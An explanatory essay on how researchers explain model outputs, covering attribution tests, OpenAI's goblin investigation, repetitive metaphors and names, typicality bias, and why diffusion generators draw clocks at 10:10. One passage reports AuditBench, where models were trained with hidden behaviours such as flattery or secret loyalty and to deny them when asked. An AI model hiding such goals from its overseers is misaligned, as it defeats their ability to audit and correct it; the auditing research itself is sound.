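An explanation can predict a model's outputs correctly without describing the model's internal steps. Someone might correctly predict "thief" every time a passage mentions a burglary, while the model is relying on the gloomy tone that such passages share. The explanation would fail on a cheerful story about a burglary, so test cases need to separate influences that usually occur together. The most demanding test is to predict what an intervention will do on a new prompt, which checks both the mechanism and how widely it applies.

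### Recovering a planted cause

Researchers can also plant the cause of an output themselves, as in the tests of attribution methods with invented facts. This tests the method, not the explanation of any particular output, but it can show that a method is wrong even if its explanations usually look convincing.

Korznikov and colleagues tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations whose true features were known. They invented 3,200 features, gave each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and combined about 20 at a time to produce the activations. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth, called TopK, recovered 43 per cent.

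When every feature was equally common, TopK found 99.9 per cent of them, while another design found 3 out of 3,200 but still explained about 67 per cent of the variance. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong features, which might help to explain DeepMind's disappointing results with autoencoders. Attribution graphs rely on features learned in a similar way, so they need the same caution.

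Real features are related, since a passage about a burglary is also about crime. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger artificial test that includes related features, some of which are special cases of others. One autoencoder design improved its reconstructions by exploiting interference between overlapping features, without learning the true features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same artificial data to check the tests that evaluate autoencoders. It includes a perfect autoencoder made from the true answers and others with scrambled parts. A test that can't rank the perfect one above the scrambled ones can't be relied on to compare autoencoders.

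Other benchmarks plant behaviour in a language model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or a secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model with different sets of tools. The most effective tools used other language models to write varied prompts for the model being tested. Observing a model in many situations can therefore reveal a hidden tendency without explaining the computation behind it.

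The way the researchers planted the behaviour greatly affected how hard the models were to investigate. Models that had learned it from artificial documents were easier than those that had learned it from demonstrations, and models with stronger training against confessing were harder still. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) argues more generally that results on such models depend strongly on how their makers trained them. *How to train your model organism* measures this by comparing the same tools on two versions of each of 80 models, the original and one retrained by a different method.

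A method's high score on causes that researchers planted is weaker evidence than it seems if all the models came from one training recipe. Nobody deliberately taught a model to write "Time is a thief", and whatever leads to the phrase may be spread over many more weights than a behaviour added in a short round of fine-tuning. Failure is more informative, because a method that can't find a simple planted cause probably can't find a natural one that is harder to detect.

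### When two explanations can both be true

Some researchers accept having many explanations, because an output can have several true ones. If a model writes the word "thief", a mention of a burglary in the prompt, a feature for theft inside the model and thousands of training documents containing a proverb could all help to explain it, because they answer different questions. Explanations can also differ in detail. One might describe the rhyme a model planned, while another lists the multiplications that carried out the plan.

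Méloux and colleagues accept this and count two explanations as incompatible only if they address the same question at the same level but name different algorithms or different places in the network. "Either is on" and "not both are on" conflict in this sense. Sometimes even a conflict may not matter. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which start from different quantities but make identical predictions, so they can use whichever is more convenient.

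Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that how well an explanation fits a model is well defined. But even if a network follows one true algorithm, researchers need evidence that distinguishes it from other candidates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report every explanation that survives their tests instead of picking one.

Saying that two explanations describe different levels doesn't reconcile them if they predict different results from the same change to the model. Suppose one researcher attributes "thief" entirely to the burglary and another attributes it entirely to the proverb. Both explanations fit the original output, and each implies that removing the cause it names would get rid of the word. If the model has both pathways and either is enough to produce "thief", a developer who removes only one will find that the model still writes the word.

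## Why models keep choosing the same metaphors and names

Researchers may be able to explain why a model keeps using the word "thief" across thousands of answers, even though they often can't explain why it used the word in one of them. They can compare how often the word appears before and after a new release, with and without a certain prompt, or in training attempts that earned high and low rewards. Over many answers, the effects of the random draw that picks each word also mostly average out.

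### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation of the company's models, which had begun to put goblins and other creatures into their metaphors. One user received an explanation that ended "because ovens are filthy little goblins", according to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026).

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. Nobody was very worried until GPT-5.4, when the creatures became even more common and OpenAI looked at which answers contained them.

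Many came from users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, an optional style whose system prompt told the model to be playful with language. Nerdy answers made up 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The prompt and the questions that users of the Nerdy style tended to ask could each explain some of this difference. But mentions had also risen from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was involved.

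To check, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the model's attempts at the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the attempts with creatures higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. Differences between tasks can't explain this, because each comparison was within one task. The attempts with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have responded to that. Replacing "goblin" with a plain word and scoring the same text again would test this, but OpenAI does not report doing so. Either way, attempts with goblins tended to score higher, so training made them more likely.

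The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the model also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI tracked answers with and without the prompt during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both. For example, if mentions with the prompt tripled from 1 to 3 per 100 answers, mentions without it might have tripled from 1 to 3 per 10,000. OpenAI infers that the habit spread from answers with the prompt to those without it. This is plausible because the same weights produce both, but some other part of training could have raised both rates. Training the model again without the Nerdy reward would test this directly.

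OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. The reward makes goblins more common in the model's outputs, some of those outputs become examples for supervised fine-tuning, and training on them makes goblins more common still. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as similar tics, though most mentions of frogs were relevant. Training on these examples could have contributed to such a loop, but the search doesn't show how large the effect was. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, although the Nerdy style was never available to its users. The loop could explain this, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the reward may also have directly increased its mentions of goblins.

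OpenAI retired the Nerdy style in March 2026, and mentions of the creatures fell. For later training, it removed the reward and filtered out examples with creature words. Because it made both changes together, it would be unclear which one had worked if a future model stopped mentioning goblins. OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.5, so for Codex it added an instruction not to mention goblins, pigeons and the other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

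The investigation explains the habit well, but not any particular use of "goblin". If people asked ChatGPT the same kinds of question before and after GPT-5.1, a rise of 175 per cent means that of every 275 mentions after the launch, 100 would have occurred anyway and 175 were extra. The investigation doesn't show whether the mention about the filthy oven was one of the 100 or one of the 175. It also doesn't explain why the model used "goblin" before anyone rewarded it, since reinforcement learning can only strengthen words that a model already writes sometimes.

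### Why time is usually a river

The goblins came from one company's training, but some habits are common to models from many companies. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They sampled at temperature 1 with top-p at 0.9, settings that allow plenty of variety. They used another model to turn each of the 1,250 answers into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When they plotted the embeddings in two dimensions, most answers fell in a large cluster where time was a river, and a smaller cluster contained variations on time as a weaver.

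Jiang and colleagues also tested models on 100 open-ended requests based on real users' requests. They measured similarity on a scale where 1 means identical and two unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79 per cent of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from rival companies, both described a range of phone cases with the words "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues suggest that different models may give similar answers because they share training data or were trained on text from other models, but they did not test either explanation.

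Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, checked these results and found that the models agreed on one metaphor rather than two. They collected 750 answers from 15 newer models and obtained 2,150 of the original project's answers, from 43 open models. Another language model then listed everything that each answer compared time to:

| Time compared to | 15 newer models | 43 open models from the original project |
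|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| A weaver or weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The columns can add up to more than 100 per cent because some answers contained several metaphors. Among the newer models' answers that gave only one, 85.1 per cent compared time to a river. The habit explains much of why a model gave that answer, since almost any model would probably have written the same thing. It explains much less about an answer that compares time to a thief, because it shows only that such answers are unusual.

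Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that the similarity scores exaggerate the problem. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will score well above two unrelated answers even if their ideas differ. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same request that used different ideas, such as a river and a thief, the typical similarity was about 0.7. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how the team sorted the ideas. Jiang and colleagues had found 61.2 per cent of pairs above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So the models do repeat ideas, but less than a comparison with unrelated answers suggests.

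Time was also a favourable example. Schaeffer and colleagues tried 11 other topics, including love, silence and food, and each model's answers about time were the most alike.

Neither team knows how often people would choose the river, which is a more serious gap. The metaphor goes back at least to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, so a model that copied human writing perfectly would also use it often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online for three prompts, but discarded the answers because they suspected language models had written most of them.

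### How a taste for the familiar could narrow a model

If models do choose the river more often than people would, human taste could be the reason. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that the people who rate answers prefer familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They cite psychological research showing that people tend to like things they have encountered before and to judge easy-to-read text as more truthful. Ratings would then favour common phrases over less common ones that were just as good.

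Zhang and colleagues write the reward as a sum. In simplified form:

> reward = quality of the answer + α × log(base model's probability of the answer)

The base model is the model before fine-tuning, and the probability it assigns to an answer serves as a measure of how familiar the answer is. The number α is the strength of the raters' bias and would be zero if they had none.

Developers don't usually train a model to maximise the reward alone, because it could drift into strange text that happens to score well. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, weighted by a number β. A standard result gives the probabilities that make the reward minus the penalty as large as possible:

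> tuned probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the last step is to divide by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1. Putting the first formula into the second adds a factor of exp(α × log(base probability) ÷ β), which is the same as the base probability raised to the power α/β. This gives:

> tuned probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality ÷ β)

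If several answers are equally good, the quality factor is the same for all of them and cancels out, leaving the base model's probability raised to a power. That power is above one whenever raters have any bias towards the familiar.

Suppose α and β are equal, so the power is 2, and treat the three metaphors from the earlier example as complete answers of equal quality. The base model gives "river" 63 per cent, "thief" 23 per cent and "weaver" 14 per cent. Squaring these probabilities and dividing each square by their total gives about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. Halving the temperature had the same effect in the earlier example, but here the narrowing is in the model's weights, so it remains when the software samples at temperature 1. A smaller β narrows the choice further. If β were a third of α, the power would be 4 and "river" would have 98 per cent.

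The raters in this example think "river" is as good a metaphor as the alternative, but they choose it because they slightly prefer what is familiar. Training then amplifies this slight preference into a strong tendency in the model.

### How much the bias explains

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings. They used 6,874 pairs in which two answers to the same question had the same correctness score. Raters tended to give higher helpfulness scores to the answer that a base model assigned a higher probability. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

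The estimates don't give the power for any real model. Zhang and colleagues measured probability per token, but the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, and the power also depends on β. The pairs may also have differed in clarity or completeness, so some of the apparent preference for familiar text could be a preference for clear writing.

To find out when the variety disappears, Zhang and colleagues had versions of Tulu 3, an open model, from different stages of training continue poems. They scored diversity as 100 per cent minus the average similarity of the continuations. The base model scored 45.4 per cent. The score fell to 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning and to 10.8 after preference tuning. About 70 per cent of the loss came before the model had trained on any preferences, which the theory doesn't directly explain. Fine-tuning examples written by other tuned models might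 introduce the bias earlier, much as OpenAI thinks its own models' goblins returned through fine-tuning data. Zhang and colleagues accept that other causes contribute, including the way supervised fine-tuning works.

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always make a model repetitive. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that it can bring a model's variety closer to the intended level, both in models that start out too repetitive and in models that start out too varied. The result depends on the model and the data.

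### Asking for five answers instead of one

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, needs no retraining. The user asks the model for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one joke. The idea is that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, but when it is asked for a range of jokes, its most typical reply is a varied list. The user can also ask only for answers with a probability below 10 per cent.

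In creative writing, verbalized sampling made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did. On the poems, the fully preference-tuned Tulu 3 kept about two thirds of the base model's diversity with verbalized sampling, but less than a quarter when asked directly. For a story beginning "Without a goodbye", one model's direct answers included three in which a woman named Elara vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, the stories were about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing behind his turntables.

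Most of the gain in variety from verbalized sampling may come from asking for several answers, with the probabilities adding little. Human judges rated the variety of jokes on a scale from 1 to 4. Direct requests scored 1.83, requests for a plain list scored 2.93, and requests for a list with probabilities scored 3.01. The probabilities helped more with poems, where the three scores were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found verbalized sampling no better than asking for a list of all possible answers, and sometimes worse. On simple questions with up to 100 answers each, GPT-4o covered 92.8 per cent of the possible answers with a plain list and 87.2 per cent when it also had to give probabilities.

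Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied metaphors by changing only the wording of the prompt, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images. Excluding answers that were hard to classify, the most effective wordings reduced the share of answers that used the most common idea from 48 per cent to about 35. The number of different ideas did not clearly increase, and more answers were hard to classify.

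These remedies show that the tuned model can still produce the less common answers, even if it rarely gives them when asked for just one. They are weaker evidence for typicality bias, because a request for five different jokes would probably produce more variety whatever had made the single joke predictable.

### Elias in the lighthouse

Elara is one of several names that models use often. Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories for *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* by giving four models five versions of the request "Write a story", 1,000 times each. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. Much of the sameness came from 11 words, at least one of which appeared in 88.3 per cent of the stories. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2 per cent, a character called Elias in 26.5 per cent, Mara in 16.7 per cent and Elara in 13.1 per cent. More than half of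 Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

Copying how often people use these words doesn't fully explain the models' habit. "Elias" occurred about 2,400 times per million words in the models' stories, compared with 2.7 times in a collection of contemporary novels. Hamilton and Mimno then searched the training data of Olmo 3 and found the name 4 times per million words in the fiction used for pretraining and 53 times per million in the stories used for later training. Only 3,053 of those 78,958 stories contained any of the 11 words.

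Typicality bias, which makes common things more common, could still explain this, because a pattern can be rare overall but more common than any one alternative. Suppose that 4 per cent of a base model's stories are about lighthouse keepers, and the other 96 per cent are split equally among 960 different kinds of story, at 0.1 per cent each. Squaring all the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 100 per cent increases the lighthouse keepers' share from 4 to 62.5 per cent.

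It is unclear whether lighthouse stories had such a lead in Olmo 3. Many of the training stories were fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and cartoons, and some had adult content. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training taught the models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult themes, which left them with a small set of safe stories. If so, both explanations could be partly right. Avoiding the other stories could have made Elias the most likely choice, and a bias towards typical text could then have made him dominant. Words from the list appeared in 8 per cent of the stories used for preference tuning and 11 per cent of those used for reinforcement learning, compared with 3 per cent of those used for supervised fine-tuning.

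Banning a model's favourite names does not stop it from repeating names. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) tested ways of preventing this repetition on 20 models, using 44,782 stories in four languages. When a model was given a list of names to avoid, it repeated new ones instead, and more of them were names that no civil register contained. In a more effective procedure, the model wrote each story with blanks for the names and suggested several sets of names, each with a probability. A program then chose a set while keeping count of the names already used. The chance that two characters picked at random from a set of stories would share a name fell from 7.3 to 0.4 per cent.

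When a banned list rules out Elias, another name becomes the model's favourite. This suggests that we need separate explanations for why the model has a favourite name and why that name is Elias. The 3,053 training stories may help explain the choice of Elias, but they don't explain why another name replaces it. The replacement fits better with something that narrows the model's choices in general, as typicality bias would.

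### Experiments that could separate the causes

Researchers could test this on Olmo 3 by removing the 3,053 stories and repeating the later stages of training. If Elias disappeared and some other name became just as common, the stories would explain why the recurring name was Elias, but not why one name recurred so often. If Elias stayed, the cause would have to lie elsewhere, perhaps in pretraining. If names became varied, the stories would be responsible for much of the repetition, and a general narrowing would be a less convincing explanation.

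Researchers could also test the formula for typicality bias on any open model with a published base version. A single power should account for the change in the ratio between the probabilities of any two equally good metaphors. A power of 2, for example, would square every such ratio. If tuning increased the lead of "river" over "thief" but also moved "weaver" ahead of "thief", raters' opinions of the metaphors, or something else in training, would have to be part of the explanation.

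Only OpenAI could run the decisive test for the goblins, which is to train four versions of a model, one for each combination of including or omitting the Nerdy reward and the creature words in the fine-tuning data. To test the river metaphor, researchers need answers that people can be shown to have written themselves. If people also chose the river about 85 per cent of the time, the models would just be repeating a human habit, and there would be no extra narrowing for typicality bias to explain.

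## Why an image generator draws one picture rather than another

Image generators also produce some pictures more often than others. If a user asks for a watch without naming a time, most generators draw the hands at ten past ten, as watch advertisements usually do. As with a language model's choice of word, the causes include chance, the prompt and the weights. But many generators can make a whole picture from a single random sample, whereas a language model needs a new one for every token.

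### From noise to a picture

Many image generators use a method called diffusion. In training, a program adds random noise to pictures, and a network called the denoiser learns to estimate the original picture from the noisy one. To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise, runs the denoiser on it and moves every value a little towards the denoiser's estimate. Suppose one value is 0.9 in the noise and the denoiser estimates 0.1. If the step covers a quarter of the gap, the value becomes 0.7. The denoiser then makes a new estimate from the slightly clearer picture, and the process repeats until no noise is left. Stable Diffusion, a family of open image models, does this on a compressed version of the picture and then decodes the result into pixels, as *Plug-and-Play Diffusion Distillation* (2024) describes.

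A network called a text encoder turns the words of the prompt into vectors. The denoiser then uses two kinds of attention, which *Attention in Diffusion Model* (2025) surveys. Self-attention passes information between parts of the picture, and cross-attention brings in information from the prompt.

Most developers strengthen the prompt's effect with a technique called guidance. At each step the denoiser makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the software exaggerates the difference. *A Review on Generative AI For Text-To-Image and Image-To-Image Generation* (2025) gives the formula, in which s is the strength of the guidance:

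> guided prediction = prediction without the prompt + s × (prediction with the prompt − prediction without it)

Suppose the prediction for one value is 0.4 without the prompt and 0.5 with it. If s is 0, the result is 0.4 and the prompt has no effect. If s is 1, the result is 0.5, and if s is 5, it is 0.9, well beyond either prediction. One network can make both predictions because developers train it with and without prompts. *Generative Models* (2026) lists OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and Stable Diffusion among the systems that adopted the technique. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) compares its effect to sampling at a low temperature, which gives up variety for quality. Strong guidance may therefore be one reason a generator's pictures look alike.

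Other generators produce a picture as a sequence of tokens, with many random draws, much as a language model writes text. Some combine the two methods.

### What the seed, the prompt and the weights decide

The seed is a number from which the software generates the starting noise. If the software adds no more noise later, the seed, prompt, settings and weights determine the picture. A researcher can therefore change one word of the prompt, keep the same noise and see how the picture changes.

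The seed, which sets the starting noise, can matter more than the particular weights. Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026), in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, report that separately trained networks often turn the same noise into nearly identical pictures, even when the networks differ in design or training procedure, or learned from non-overlapping parts of a dataset. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 tiny photographs, one network's pictures predicted another's with an r² (the share of variance explained) of 0.93. The two networks had different weights, so their pictures probably depend mostly on what they shared, such as the training data.

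The design of the network also affects which picture it produces. In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) trained several versions of a common denoiser on the same 1,000 photographs of faces, then gave each version the same noise. Some versions differed in their number of pooling layers, which shrink the picture inside the network so that each calculation covers a wider area.

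| Version of the network | What it drew |
|---|---|
| Standard, with three pooling layers | New and fairly realistic faces |
| Four pooling layers | Mostly copies of training photographs |
| Two pooling layers | Badly distorted faces |
| Fewer channels (numbers stored for each position) | Blurred faces |
| Opposite edges of the picture joined together | Faces without a consistent layout |

These results are compatible with the near-identical pictures that Niedoba and colleagues describe. The networks in that study had established designs and far more training data, while Levine and Weiss deliberately changed a working design and used a small dataset.

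Users of commercial generators often can't separate these causes. *It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026) used two platforms that offer many companies' models and found that neither reveals the seed, the exact version of a model or any processing of the prompt. One model, Ideogram, has an option that rewrites the prompt before drawing. When a prompt is rewritten, a detail that seems to come from the model's own tendencies may come from words the user never saw.

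### Clocks at ten past ten

A clock is a useful test because anyone can check whether its hands show the right time. In October 2026, Cazzaniga asked 52 models for pictures of three identical clocks. With no time in the prompt, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67 per cent of the pictures. Cazzaniga then asked the 20 most current models for clocks at 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20:

| What the request contained | All three clocks correct | All three at 10:10 |
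|---|---|---|
| No time | – | 69% |
| The times in digits | 34% | 21% |
| The position of each hand in words | 30% | 18% |
| The same words and a drawing of the three dials | 75% | 2% |

Two AI models read every clock without being given the time that was in the prompt. They agreed on 96 per cent, and a third model or Cazzaniga settled the rest. The drawing also made some clocks look flatter and simpler, so part of the improvement may come from dials that were easier to draw or read.

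The averages hide large differences among the newest models. GPT 2.5 Flare, GPT 2.5 Sunburst and Seedream 5 Pro have largely overcome the problem, and drew every requested time correctly from digits alone. Flux.2 Max, Flux.2 Pro and MAI Image 2.5 put every clock at 10:10, whatever time the text gave. With the drawing, MAI Image 2.5 got all nine pictures right, but Flux.2 Max got only three.

In an earlier trial, six pictures contained the requested time as text, for example in a watch's date window, while the hands stayed at 10:10. The prompt had affected these pictures, but not the position of the hands.

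The usual explanation for 10:10 is that clocks in the training photographs mostly show that time. Advertisers have set watches to 10:10 for decades, and Cazzaniga cites a 2017 experiment by Karim and colleagues that linked the setting to a more positive emotional response to the watch. The explanation is plausible for the default, but Cazzaniga did not test it. It also doesn't account for why prompts that name another time so often fail.

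Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, studied that failure in four older models. Fewer than 1 per cent of the clocks had both hands within 6 degrees (the angle a minute hand moves in one minute) of the right position. Hands pointing in random directions would pass this test about 0.1 per cent of the time. The average error was about 90 degrees, as it would be if the hands were unrelated to the prompt.

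The researchers then fine-tuned one of these models, Stable Diffusion 2.1, on 10,406 pictures of clocks that covered nearly every time and showed 10:10 less often than the average time. When the prompts gave the time as text, accuracy stayed below 1 per cent, so balanced examples weren't enough. When the researchers replaced the text with two new tokens that encoded the angles of the hands, accuracy rose to between 63 and 78 per cent, depending on which AI system read the clocks. Human readers put it at 75 per cent.

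The new tokens described each angle by two coordinates on a circle, so 11:59 and 12:00 had almost the same description. When the tokens used a single number for each angle instead, accuracy fell back below 1 per cent. The denoiser therefore seems to have received the time in the prompt in a form it couldn't turn into angles. This can't be a limit of text prompts in general, since GPT 2.5 Flare and several other newer models draw the right time from text. Far more training on balanced pictures might also have worked.

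The tendency to draw clocks at 10:10 may need two explanations, as the recurring name Elias did. The encoding of the prompt could explain why a requested time has no effect, and advertising photographs could explain why the clock shows 10:10 instead. Developers could test the advertising explanation by training two copies of a model, one on the original photographs and one on photographs edited so that the clocks show every time equally often. If both copies still drew 10:10 when the prompt gave no time, the advertisements would not be the cause.

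### Pictures as mosaics of training patches

For some small image generators, researchers can predict an individual picture from the training data and the starting noise. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) starts from the puzzle that a denoiser that did its training task perfectly could only copy its training pictures.

The best possible estimate of the original picture is an average of all the training pictures, with more weight for those closer to the current noisy one. In simplified form:

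> weight of a training picture ∝ exp(−distance² ÷ (2 × noise level²))

Suppose there are only two training pictures, each a single pixel, with black as −1 and white as 1. The current value is 0.2, slightly nearer to white. White gets 60 per cent of the weight at a noise level of 1, 83 per cent at 0.5, and 99.8 per cent at 0.25. Each step also moves the value towards white, which increases white's weight further. Eventually one training picture has all the weight, and the output is a copy of it.

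Real generators do produce new pictures, so their denoisers must fall short of this ideal. Kamb and Ganguli looked for the reason in convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture. They assumed locality, meaning that the estimate for a pixel depends only on a small window around it, and equivariance, meaning that the network follows the same rule everywhere, so shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount.

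They then derived the best estimate that a denoiser could make within these limits. The formula has the same form as before but compares windows instead of whole pictures. A window can match a patch from any position in any training picture. One corner of the output can come to match a patch from one photograph and the opposite corner a patch from another, so the result is a mosaic of training patches.

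The theory's simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white. With windows of 3 by 3 pixels, the theory allows any black-and-white pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour of its own window. A picture with a black half and a white half is allowed, because even next to the boundary, at least six of the nine pixels in a pixel's window share its colour. A single black pixel on a white background is not allowed, because the other eight pixels in its window are white.

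Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory on two kinds of convolutional network and four sets of small pictures (handwritten digits, clothes, faces and various objects). They set the size of the window at each stage to match the trained networks, then gave the theory and the networks the same noise. The median r² between their outputs ranged from 0.89 to 0.96. For faces, a version of the theory in which patches had to come from the same position in the training picture matched one of the networks better, probably because eyes and mouths appear in similar places in every photograph.

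The theory also explains why image generators sometimes draw the wrong number of limbs. The windows shrink as the picture develops, and in the last stages they are less than about 5 pixels wide. Parts of a pair of trousers that are further apart than this develop independently, so nothing keeps the number of legs at two. Starting from the same noise as the trained networks, the theory produced the same three-legged trousers and three-armed tops. This is stronger evidence for the theory than a high average score, because it would be hard to reproduce these mistakes by accident.

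### Where the patch theory fails

Self-attention violates the theory's assumption of locality because it lets distant parts of a picture influence one another. For a network with self-attention trained on CIFAR-10, the theory's predictions matched the network's outputs with a median r² of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a denoiser that only copies training images. Where the theory predicted an incoherent mosaic, the network often produced a similar picture that formed a recognisable object. Kamb and Ganguli have no full theory of how attention does this.

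Niedoba and colleagues later compared several ways of predicting the pictures of another network, called NCSN++:

| Method | r² on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| A second trained network | 0.93 |
| The best patch method, tuned to imitate a trained network | 0.76 |
| A linear filter | 0.72 |
| Kamb and Ganguli's patch theory | 0.66 |
| The ideal denoiser, which only copies | −0.14 |

The linear filter uses no patches, only the average training picture and a table of how pixel values vary together across the training pictures, yet its predictions were more accurate than the patch theory's. An r² of around 0.7 is therefore weak evidence that a network assembles patches. Much of the score may come from broad areas of light and colour, which simpler methods can also predict. The evidence for patches is still good for networks without attention, where the theory fit much more closely.

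Locality explains only part of the result even there. Levine and Weiss point out that using fewer channels blurred the generated faces without changing the area each calculation covered. A full theory would have to include features of the network's design such as the number of channels.

It is unclear how much large generators depend on connections between distant parts of a picture. *Can We Achieve Efficient Diffusion without Self-Attention?* (2025) replaced every self-attention layer in Stable Diffusion with a layer limited to a 13-by-13 window, and the pictures remained coherent. *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* (2025) argues that a purely local denoiser must fail during one short stage of the process, and that a network needs to take in the whole picture only around that stage. Together, these papers suggest that a theory of local patches could describe most of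 the steps, though the rest would need another explanation.

The theory is also hard to apply because it compares each noisy picture with the entire training set, which takes a lot of calculation. *Fast and Scalable Analytical Diffusion* (2026) found that only a small fraction of the training pictures matter at any noise level. It extended this type of theory to ImageNet-1K, a large and varied collection of photographs, by selecting that fraction at each step. This makes larger tests possible, but explaining a generator that follows prompts would also require a theory of how the text affects the picture.

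### Which word and which photographs

A user may only want to know which word in the prompt put a lighthouse in the picture. A researcher can look for that word in the denoiser's cross-attention weights, which measure how strongly each part of the picture draws on each word. The researcher can display the weights for "lighthouse" as a map that is brightest where that word had the most weight.

*Attention of a Kiss* (2025) made such maps for a video generator. Over 15 steps, the composition seemed largely fixed from the start, and later steps added detail. If that is generally true, a map from the last step would miss the stage when the word had its main effect.

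An attention map shows where the information from a word went, but not how it affected the picture. *AttentionBender* (2026) describes a tool that can move or distort the map for a chosen word, at chosen steps and layers, so that users can test whether the picture changes accordingly. The project made more than 4,500 videos this way, though its aims were partly artistic. A simpler test is to delete the word and generate the picture again from the same noise.

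The clock experiments provide some evidence that links between words and regions matter. During much of the training, Güzelant and colleagues let the token for each hand influence only the area around that hand, or only the clock. Accuracy, based on GPT-5.6's readings of the images, was 71.8 per cent with these restrictions and 9.4 per cent without them. The model was given the same angles in both cases, but it learned to use them much better when training tied each angle to the right part of the picture.

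Researchers can also train sparse autoencoders on a denoiser's activations, then switch a feature on or off while keeping the noise the same. The denoiser runs at every step, and a feature that changes the layout early might change only textures later, so they need to test each feature at several steps.

Researchers can use unlearning to trace a picture to training photographs. They adjust the model until it is worse at producing the picture, then check which training photographs it also reconstructs less well. This takes far less computation than retraining the model without each photograph but, like influence functions, may not give the same result.

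The patch theory is more exact because it matches every pixel of its finished picture to one training patch. But a matching patch may not be necessary to produce the picture. Niedoba and colleagues note that networks trained on separate parts of a dataset can still draw nearly the same picture from the same noise. When that happens, removing any one photograph would probably change very little, just as removing one of 5,000 copies of a proverb would. Something that many photographs have in common would explain the picture better.

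### Lighthouses and palaces

The subjects that image generators draw can be as predictable as the way they draw clock hands. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, connected two models in a loop. Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture from a prompt, LLaVA described the picture, and the description became the next prompt. One starting prompt, quoted in PetaPixel's *AI Image Generators Resort Back to the Same 12 Photo Styles* (2025), was about someone alone in nature who finds an old book with exactly eight pages.

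The researchers ran 700 loops of 100 rounds each, with varied prompts and seven temperature settings. Every loop ended in generic pictures, which the researchers sorted into 12 motifs, including stormy lighthouses and palatial interiors. Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them* reports that the same happened with four other image generators and four other describing models, and with longer prompts. In loops of up to 1,000 rounds, the pictures settled on one motif after about 100 rounds, then sometimes switched suddenly to another several hundred rounds later.

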